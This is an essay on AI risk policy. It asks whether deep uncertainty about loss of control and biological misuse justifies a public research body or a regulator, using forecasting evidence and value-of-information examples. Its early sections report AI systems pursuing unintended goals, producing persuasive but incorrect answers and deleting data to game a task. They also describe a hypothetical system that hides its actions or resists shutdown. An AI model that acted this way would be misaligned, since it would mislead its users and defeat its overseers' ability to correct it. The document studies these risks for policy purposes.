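# Whether Deep Uncertainty About Long-Run AI Risks Justifies a Dedicated Government Research Body

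## The question and the kinds of public body it concerns

Many governments have to decide what to do about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) when nobody can say how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Some researchers, and the heads of some companies that build the most capable systems, believe these systems could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Other researchers find such outcomes implausible, and there is no run of past cases from which to calculate a probability. One proposal is for governments to set up a public research institution to study the risks, and its supporters cite this uncertainty as a reason to do so. A more demanding proposal would give an agency legal power over the companies.

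*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) describes a case in which scientists at an American regulatory agency tell its head that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They cannot quantify the risk precisely, but most researchers in the field think the technology is remarkably dangerous. The head of the agency must choose whether to act on this or wait for better numbers. Tokson, a law professor, believes that AI experts agree about the danger to a similar degree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found wider disagreement about the loss of human control over AI. Some experts think the idea is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

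Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 about bioterrorists using AI to create weapons and about models whose abilities outrun their developers' control, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both men sell the technology they were describing, which is some reason to discount their warnings. Officials at the meeting drew opposite conclusions, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk...*. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore such warnings and called for a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control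 were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global structure.

### The two risks, and what makes them long-run

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and didn't collect it. The agent had learned to go to that place rather than to get the coin, because both aims had required the same actions during training.

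A badly chosen reward can produce the same kind of fault. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained AI systems on human feedback about their answers. The answers became more convincing to the people judging them, but not correct more often. In these cases, a system's "aims" are a pattern in what it does, and the word does not imply that the system is conscious.

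Neither fault hurt anyone. The worry is that a far more capable system with a fault of this sort could give false information, conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown, and so continue on its course. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for the case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require a system with sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully, and people who have given it the access and opportunity to do damage. The harmful tendency could come from misalignment, or from a person deliberately directing the system to undermine control.

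Biological misuse means using AI to help make or spread a harmful biological agent. For example, someone with little laboratory training who cannot get a dangerous virus to grow could describe the failed step to a chatbot and receive a diagnosis that once took an experienced virologist. This can happen even when the system has no fault and does exactly what its user asks. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The study did not measure whether anyone could produce a weapon, and some experts argue that most novices would still be unable to obtain the equipment and regulated materials and carry out the procedures. Several companies nonetheless released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice.

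A risk is long-run if it depends on systems that nobody has built yet or on effects that nobody has seen yet. The term describes the state of the evidence more than the timing of the risk, and an AI system that does not exist today may exist next year. Loss of control depends mainly on future systems. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities, but noted that the relevant ones were improving. For biological misuse, many of the models already exist, but it is unknown how much they help a would-be attacker. Laws and treaties restrict the experiments that would measure this directly, so researchers often use harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

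Investigators can document cases of fraud that uses AI-generated voices or images, though they cannot yet count them accurately. The evidence about long-run risks, by contrast, comes largely from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

### Four things a government can do

A government that takes such a warning seriously can respond in four ways, which run from the least coercive to the most.

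1. **Pay for research.** The government gives money to universities or other organisations, and they do the work. The US National Science Foundation, in NSF's *Super Intelligence*, describes itself as a major federal funder of research on "SI", its current label for the field. Taxpayers bear the cost, and no company has to do anything.

2. **Do research itself.** The government hires scientists, gives them computing power and runs its own experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sits in the Cabinet Office, does this.

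3. **Require information.** The law obliges companies to hand over test results or to report accidents. A company can go on building and selling what it likes, but it can no longer keep that knowledge to itself. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers share AI test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order containing that requirement in January 2025, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI innovation and trustworthiness* (2025) recounts.

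4. **Impose binding rules.** The government tells companies what they must do or may not do, and punishes those that disobey. It may also make them obtain permission before they act. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Tokson supported in 2024, would have placed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most capable models.

The largest change is from doing research to requiring information. Until then, the government can use only money and persuasion, and companies can legally decline to cooperate. A duty to report is compulsory, even though it doesn't restrict a company's products. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman's proposals to the Security Council included "accurate and speedy" incident reporting. This would be voluntary cooperation only if companies were free not to report.

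A research body is a public institution that conducts research, funds it, or does both. It also gives advice, but it cannot order anyone to change what they do. A regulatory agency is a public institution that can make binding rules, grant or refuse permission, and punish breaches. Either kind of institution could have the power to require information. A body that can demand a company's test records but has no say over what the company does next is still a research body on this definition, though an unusually powerful one.

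An evaluator, meaning an institution that tests AI models, lies between the two. Its daily work is research, but it studies a particular company's product, and a poor result can drive away the company's customers or bring it unwelcome attention from ministers. Brookings describes an older example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which since 2017 has tested facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily. NIST ranks the programs by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and racial background. Buyers can use the ranking to choose a program, but a developer with a bad score may still sell its own.

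AISI began on similar terms. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the new institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026), also works through voluntary agreements.

An evaluator need not stay in that middle position. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published shortly before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, called for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach in Britain. Brookings wanted Congress to give the American institute a permanent basis in law but keep its testing voluntary. If a company can refuse access or do badly in testing without legal consequences, the evaluator is a research body whose testing is influential. It becomes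 a regulator, whatever it is called, when a company cannot release a model without passing its tests.

### The argument for a research body

The argument for creating a research body has four premises:

1. The risks are deeply uncertain.
2. Knowing more would change decisions that matter.
3. Research can supply the knowledge in time.
4. A dedicated public body would supply it better than firms, universities or existing agencies.

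Therefore government should create one.

Premise 1 is stronger than the claim that the future is hard to predict. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. These disagreements concern how the danger would arise as well as its size.

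Premise 2 connects knowledge with action. If a government would adopt the same policy whatever its scientists found, even excellent findings would give it no reason of this kind to pay for the research. The premise therefore requires real decisions that could go either way. One example, from Bengio and colleagues, is whether to let AI systems operate in critical settings such as energy grids. Keeping them out gives up benefits, but letting them in raises the risk if the safeguards are inadequate, so a reliable finding about the safeguards could change the decision. Bengio and colleagues call the wider predicament an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

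Premise 3 is about whether research can produce answers in time, as well as whether it can produce them at all. An accurate answer doesn't help a decision-maker if it arrives after the decision. In 2023 the UK government hoped that its institute's tests would serve as an early warning system, and gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The government also conceded that tests might fail to find the limits of what a model can do. Someone can accept that scientists will one day understand these systems and still reject the premise because they think the systems are changing faster than the science.

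Premise 4 compares a public body with a private one, and a dedicated body with an existing one. The UK government gave three reasons for preferring a public body: companies' own safety research follows no common standard, outsiders cannot verify the results, and tests that touch on national security require secrets that only governments hold. Brookings adds that companies rushing to release a product can skimp on protection, and that only a government agency has the authority to bring together everyone concerned. The British document is a government's explanation of its own decision, so it is better read as a statement of the case than as evidence for it. The case for a dedicated body needs separate support, because even if all these reasons hold, a government might do better to give the task to a laboratory or standards institute that it already runs.

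Only the first premise concerns uncertainty. Someone can accept that the risks are deeply uncertain without accepting that public money should fund research on them, let alone that the research needs its own institution.

### The separate claim about a regulator

Some people also conclude that deep uncertainty about a possible catastrophe justifies a regulatory agency. Tokson argues for regulation in general and does not ask for a new agency, but the case for one would need reasoning like his. His more modest claim is that uncertainty does not rule out regulation, since policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to quantify those risks fully. His bolder claim is that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, governments should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and that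 for AI this means meaningful regulation now. He allows that regulation could still be a mistake on other grounds, for instance if officials judged that the lost benefits of AI outweighed the harms.

Tokson was answering the writers of AI Snake Oil, a publication by computer scientists sceptical of such rules. He quotes their principle that a government must not restrict what people do because of a contested belief if a reasonable person could refuse to share it. That principle applies very differently to the two institutions, because a licensing rule stops people from building things and a grant to a university laboratory does not.

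The case for a regulator therefore needs premises that the case for a research body does not. Supporters of a regulator must show that a government may coerce people on the basis of a disputed belief, that today's knowledge is enough to write a rule that would reduce the danger, and that the reduction would outweigh the rule's drawbacks.

The case for regulation does not depend on the case for a research body either. If research could never settle how dangerous advanced AI is, or could settle it only too late, Premise 3 would be false and the argument for a research body would fail. An official who follows maximin would still have as much reason to regulate as before. If instead two years of well-funded work would settle the matter, the research body would seem well worth funding, but the same official might hesitate to write permanent rules before the results came in.

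One can therefore accept both conclusions, either one, or neither. The present US government, for example, opposes new global constraints on AI but still maintains an AI evaluator. That evaluator's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

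## What deep uncertainty is, and whether AI risks meet the definition

The argument for a research body starts from the claim that the risks of advanced AI are deeply uncertain. Every forecast is somewhat uncertain, so the claim needs a definition of deep uncertainty that distinguishes the chance of losing control over AI from, say, a driver's chance of crashing.

### Known odds, Knight's uncertainty and deep uncertainty

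In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Someone with a perfect die can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. An insurer cannot deduce the chance that a building will burn, but can estimate it by counting how many similar buildings burned in earlier years. Knight contrasted both cases with that of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can estimate whether the extension will be profitable, and even how far to trust that estimate, but the decision is so unlike any other that no table of past cases could supply the odds.

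The distinction matters in business because firms can pool measurable losses. A champagne maker never knows which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and adds the loss to the price. A firm can't do this with a single decision, such as whether to extend a factory. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, since even similar buildings differ somewhat and every factory extension has something in common with others. He also observed that people often judge an estimate by the estimator's past record.

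*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, described a more severe condition called deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, people may not know, or may disagree about, how the main forces affect one another (the model), how likely different outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes.

Knight's manufacturer lacks only the probabilities. He knows how a factory makes money, and he would rather have a profit than a loss.

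A group can also be deeply uncertain when each of its members feels sure. If two ministers are certain of opposite things and no evidence can make them agree, their government is deeply uncertain. Lempert and colleagues expected such disputes to be common in long-term policy, because people with a stake in the result will choose probabilities that support the policy they already want. Evidence can sometimes settle a dispute. Scientists might agree closely enough on how the climate responds to greenhouse gases to convince any reasonable person, but Lempert and colleagues did not think anyone could produce such convincing agreement on the chance that new technology will make emissions much cheaper to cut.

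### Four cases, from dice to AI

| Case | What the odds rest on | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Dice game | The shape of the die | Risk with known odds |
| Car insurance | Accidents among similar drivers | Risk with measured odds |
| Asteroid impact | Counts of small impacts, extended to large ones | Risk with roughly estimated odds |
| Loss of control over AI | Personal judgement, with no agreed model | Deep uncertainty |

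*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses car insurance to show that an imperfect estimate can still be good enough to set a price. Insurers can base their estimate on any of several sets of past drivers, and the choice might change it by 20% or so. Tokson was answering Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, when he defended regulation.

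Asteroids are a more instructive case because they show that an event can be unprecedented without being deeply uncertain. Nobody has observed an impact that destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to large asteroids. Data from nuclear tests then help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

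Researchers have no comparable method for loss of control over AI. They disagree about the model, meaning what future systems will do, and about the probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

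It is less clear that they disagree about values. Nobody in this debate welcomes human extinction, but some count only the deaths of those alive at the time, while others also count everyone who would never be born. This affects how much of AI's benefit they would give up to make extinction less likely.

Two people may also give different probabilities for an AI risk only because they assume different amounts of safety work. An astronomer can avoid this problem by stating the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect it. As a reader commented beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a good product.

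Disagreement among experts may not be enough to show deep uncertainty, because some of them may disagree only because they know less about the subject. Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety and that those who knew them least were also the least worried. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unequal knowledge, which teaching might correct. But the finding doesn't establish that the worried experts are right, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. It also can't explain why people who argued about the question for months in 2022 still disagreed widely at the end.

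### The case against the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using existing estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, though they do not object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good predictions, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

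To estimate a probability from past cases, forecasters need a reference class, which is a set of cases that resemble the event in question. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that history can offer qualitative lessons, but say it can't provide a probability that a minister could defend to the public.

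A theory could in principle make up for the lack of past cases, as physics partly does for asteroids. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker than those used to estimate asteroid risk. Even if it were correct, it would not establish whether people could control such an AI.

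Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's record on other subjects is also no evidence of skill at predicting extinction from AI. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings.

They add a statistical argument about rare events of any kind. Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true probability. F always states it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. For a danger with one chance in a million, F says one in a million and G says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. A government that relied on G would greatly overspend on remote dangers.

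This would be very hard to discover from their records. The two give identical forecasts for 99% of events, and the usual scoring rules give them nearly the same average score on the rest. One common rule uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, F beats G by about 0.009 points. If it does, F loses to G by 2.3 points, which cancels the gains from about 250 events that did not happen. F still scores higher on average, but the difference is so small that luck can hide it for a very long time.

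Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to make on the order of 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error of each forecast, the total rises to about a trillion. Both totals are for the case where F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck on ordinary events affects both scores equally and cancels out, and a rough calculation on otherwise the same assumptions brings the first total down to about 100,000. About 1,000 of those forecasts would be for events with a true probability below 1%. The published figures therefore overstate the problem when forecasters can be scored on the same events, but no forecaster of existential risks has a record of anywhere near 100,000 forecasts.

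The logarithmic scoring rule also gives cautious forecasters a reason to overestimate small probabilities. Anyone who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while overstating a tiny probability adds almost no penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect selection bias, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers.

### The 2022 tournament and later forecasts

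Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the task. The organisers designed the four stages to reward both accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody could receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction, they rewarded long-range forecasts partly by how well participants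 predicted one another's answers.

The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through their differences. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of these differences came from general views of the world that went well beyond AI.

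By September 2025, the organisers could check the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had also expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they did not underestimate all new technology.

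Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who wanted to trust these risk estimates to prefer the superforecasters'. The results give that advice little support. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and the experts did better on AI progress. The results do support Narayanan and Kapoor's larger point about track records, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. The scores therefore gave almost no guidance on whose long-run estimates to believe.

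The institute now also runs a standing panel that makes monthly forecasts, with 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked panel members how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answer was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

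The 2022 question was about extinction, a much worse outcome, so these figures are not evidence that experts have grown more worried since then. They do indicate that part of the uncertainty is about the speed of progress, which people will be able to observe by 2030. Panel members also considered smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such disasters occur, forecasters will have some relevant cases to learn from, though none that resembles extinction.

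As of March 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a mean probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three percentage points of this to AI, which is close to the 3% that AI experts gave in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that published medians would anchor later forecasters. If that happened here, the agreement is very little evidence that the 3% is right.

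Forecasts about biological misuse have somewhat more evidence behind them, from past epidemics and laboratory work. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology about the yearly risk of a serious human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems acquired certain abilities. The experts still relied on judgement, and there is no record of AI-assisted attacks to check their estimates against.

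### Can rough estimates still help?

Tokson believes that experts can estimate the chance of human extinction by breaking the scenario into parts, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying. Someone would have to build an AI more capable than humans, the AI would have to pursue aims at odds with human interests, and people would have to die out as a result. He argues that each part has precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go. Researchers trained one system to sort data quickly, and it deleted all the data because that was the quickest way. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

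The precedents make each step easier to believe, but they leave its probability very uncertain. An estimate based on the species that humans have wiped out would differ greatly from one based on the many that have survived alongside humans. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps compounds the error. If each is between 10% and 50%, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 12.5%. Tokson accepts that the precedents are imperfect and that the result is only a rough estimate. He also cites a survey in which most AI experts gave extinction or something equivalent a probability of at least 10%, well above the 3% median from the tournament's AI experts.

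Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining Metaculus, argues more modestly that even rough estimates are useful, because they make people say what they expect and what would change their minds. Phrases about likelihood do this badly because people interpret them differently. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* cites research in which people assigned numbers to such phrases, and the middle half of the answers for "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

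In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. If a cyberattack using AI shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in 1,000, and the worried person only to 10.2%. Their estimates would change by such different amounts because the sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and the worried person gives it 80%, a disagreement that events could settle.

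The sceptic's figures in Hickman's example are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, gives a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe by that route alone. That is ten times the sceptic's original estimate for all routes combined, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. Hickman may not have intended the mistake, but it strengthens the example, because a sceptic who had only said "very unlikely" each time would not have noticed it.

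None of this makes the estimates accurate, because beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Hickman's argument supports using probabilities to organise a discussion, but it gives a government much less reason to put 3% or 10% into a cost-benefit calculation and act on the result.

Weak estimates do not show that the risk is small, either. If a broken thermometer reads 40 degrees, a doctor should not conclude that the patient is well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. They find the arguments that the figures are too low less persuasive, and set those arguments aside because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom must justify their own figures. That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to defend a policy, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

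Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event. Another reader of their essay objected that nobody can be confident about which policies would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor intended to defend the claim in a later essay, and they would need evidence for it that their own criticisms don't rule out.

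### What both sides can grant

The two camps are closer on forecasting than their argument about regulation suggests. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous and who helped to organise the 2022 tournament, has acknowledged the limits of forecasting. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that his original programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have an answer, not to measure extreme risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) went further in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describing forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long run are hard to find.

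Narayanan co-wrote the paper on the expert panel with Murphy, Tetlock, Ezra Karger and others. His involvement is consistent with his essay with Kapoor, which recommended forecasting AI's abilities and its effects on the economy. Such forecasts prove right or wrong within a few years, so people can learn who makes them well.

Both camps can also use probabilities as Lempert and colleagues suggested, by asking how different an uncertain probability would have to be to change the best decision. Suppose that an inexpensive safeguard is worth having at any risk above one in 10,000. People who put the risk at 0.38% and people who put it at 12% can then both support it. If a more drastic measure makes sense only above 5%, they will disagree about it, but they will know that the question that matters is whether the risk exceeds 5%.

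Evidence may not resolve some of their disagreements. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, distinguishes uncertainty about facts, which more information might remove, from uncertainty about what is possible or how to frame the problem, which might remain. She was writing about narrow AI in public services, but the distinction applies at least as well to systems that nobody has built.

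Accepting that the risk is deeply uncertain, and that no current estimate deserves much confidence, therefore does not commit anyone to believing that it is large or small. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the danger is negligible. Tokson would want governments to do more, but he would have no reason to oppose such policies.

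## The value of information: how not knowing can be a reason to pay for research

People who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is could still agree to pay for research on it. Whether that research is worth funding depends on what the government would do with the results. Economists measure its worth by the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it.

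Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, defined it formally for an authority deciding whether to control pollution. An authority that will learn more before it chooses can pick the best policy for each thing it might learn. An authority that must choose now has to pick one policy for every case. The value of the information is the difference between the two:

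Value of information = expected result of choosing after learning − expected result of the best choice now

If learning is free, the value can't be negative, because the authority can always ignore what it learns. It can easily be zero, though.

### A study before a decision

Suppose a government is deciding whether to impose strict safety rules on a new technology. The rules would prevent all the harm, but they would cost 10 whether the technology is safe or dangerous, because companies would have to comply and some useful products would never appear. Having no rules would cost nothing if the technology is safe and 100 if it is dangerous. These numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of pounds.

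If officials think there is a 10% chance of danger, having no rules has an expected cost of 10, the same as imposing them, so they have no reason to prefer either policy. They would impose the rules at a higher probability and not at a lower one.

Now suppose someone could tell them whether the technology was dangerous. There is a 90% chance they would hear that it was safe and pay nothing, and a 10% chance they would hear that it was dangerous and pay 10 for the rules. Their expected cost would fall from 10 to 1, so perfect knowledge is worth 9.

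Real studies make mistakes. Suppose the only available study is right 80% of the time, whether the technology is safe or dangerous. If 100 out of 1,000 such technologies are dangerous, the study would correctly label 80 of them dangerous, but it would also label 180 of the 900 safe ones dangerous. It would label the other 740 safe, including 20 that are dangerous.

After an alarm, the chance of danger is 80 in 260, or 31%, so the government imposes the rules. After an all-clear, the chance is 20 in 740, or 2.7%, so it does not. It pays 10 for each of the 260 alarms and 100 for each of the 20 dangers that the study missed. The total is 4,600, or an average of 4.6 per technology, compared with 10 without the study. The study is therefore worth 5.4 per technology, even though more than two-thirds of its alarms are false, and the government should buy it at any lower price.

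### When no result would change the decision

The same study is worth nothing to officials who start with a 0.1% chance of danger, because an alarm would raise their estimate only to 0.4%, still far too low to justify the rules. It is also worth nothing to officials who start at 90%, because an all-clear would lower their estimate only to 69%, and they would impose the rules anyway. In both cases officials would learn something without changing their decision.

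With these costs, the study has value only if the initial estimate is between about 2.7% and 31%. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament show how much the starting point matters, although they were about extinction rather than this invented technology. The study is worth nothing to someone who starts from the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and 0.2 to someone who starts from the AI experts' median of 3%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and at 12% the study is worth 4.9. People who disagree about a risk will therefore often disagree about the value of studying it.

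A worse possible disaster can make research more or less valuable, depending on how likely officials think it is. If the harm is 10,000 rather than 100, the rules are worth having at any chance of danger above 0.1%. Officials who start at 0.1% are now right at that threshold, so the study that was worthless to them when the harm was 100 is worth about 6. Officials who start at 10% would have paid 5.4 for the study when the harm was 100. Now it is worth nothing to them, because they would impose the rules even after an all-clear, which would still leave a 2.7% chance of losing 10,000. The study would have to be much more accurate before an all-clear could change their minds.

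The study's value also depends on whether the government acts on it. If lobbying or inertia kept officials from imposing the rules after half of the alarms, the study would be worth 2.7 instead of 5.4. If they never acted, it would be worth nothing.

### When the harm could come first

So far, the technology has done no harm while the government waits for the study. Suppose instead that a dangerous technology may cause its harm before the study reports. Waiting then has an expected cost of 4.6 plus 7.2 times the chance of this happening. (A dangerous technology costs an average of 28 if the study reports in time, since the study catches 80% of dangers, and 100 if it doesn't. The difference is 72, and there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous.)

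Imposing the rules now costs 10, so waiting is better as long as the chance that a danger would strike early is below 75%. That threshold depends on the starting estimate of 10%, and falls to about 8% if the estimate is 25%. People who are already fairly worried should therefore tolerate much less delay, even if they agree with everyone else about how good the study is and how long it will take.

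### Deciding without probabilities

All of these results need an initial probability of danger, and under deep uncertainty nobody has one that others must accept. A government can instead use a decision rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as minimax regret. Under this rule, it compares how far each policy could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

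In the example, the best choice in hindsight costs 0 if the technology is safe and 10 if it is dangerous. Strict rules therefore have a regret of 10 if the technology is safe and none if it is dangerous. Having no rules has a regret of 90 if it is dangerous. The table adds two policies, waiting for the original study and waiting for a study that is right 95% of the time whether the technology is safe or dangerous. It assumes that no harm occurs before the results arrive.

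| Policy | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No rules | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Wait for the 80% study | 2 | 28 | 18 |
| Wait for the 95% study | 0.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 |

Under minimax regret, the government should wait for a study only if the study detects more than about 89% of dangers. It should therefore wait if it can get the 95% study, but impose the rules now if it can only get the 80% study.

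Even this result depends on some probabilities. The costs of waiting in the table are averages over the study's mistakes, so officials have to know how often it is wrong. If they looked only at the worst case, in which the study misses a danger and the government pays 100, they would prefer rules now to any study that could make that mistake. They also need to believe that harm is unlikely to come before the report, because waiting for the 95% study loses its advantage if a dangerous technology has more than about a 6% chance of causing harm by then.

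Maximin, which Tokson wants governments to follow for AI, compares options only by their worst possible costs. In this example, strict rules never cost more than 10. Waiting for either study costs more than that if the technology is dangerous, and only a study that never missed a danger could keep the worst cost to 10. Someone who follows maximin therefore has no reason here to wait for research before adopting strict rules.

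Deep uncertainty therefore doesn't by itself favour doing research first. Two governments that know equally little can reasonably make opposite choices if they follow different decision rules or one has access to better research. Anyone who argues that ignorance justifies research has to say which decision rule they are using and how reliable they expect the research to be.

### Option value and irreversible choices

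The example also treats the choice of rules as final. In practice, a government can often reverse its choice, and some policies are easier to reverse than others. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974).

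The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. Nobody knows yet whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Preserving it throughout will yield 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later will yield 140 in either case. A government that waits can find out which is true and then take the larger amount. A government that clears the forest today gives up the chance of 320, because it can't put the forest back.

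Henry generalized from cases like this, concluding that someone who expects to learn more before making later choices should take a less irreversible position today. This is known as the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave people a series of portfolio and investment decisions and found that their choices strongly supported the effect.

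This argument can support early rules on AI just as well as delay. Fisher and Hanemann studied lakes polluted by sewage, where inaction was the irreversible choice. Nutrients in the sewage feed algae, and the trout die out. If the authority cleans up the inflow too late, another species may have replaced the trout, which then never return. An authority that controls the pollution now can let it resume if the lake turns out to have been in no danger, but one that waits may learn of the danger too late to save the lake.

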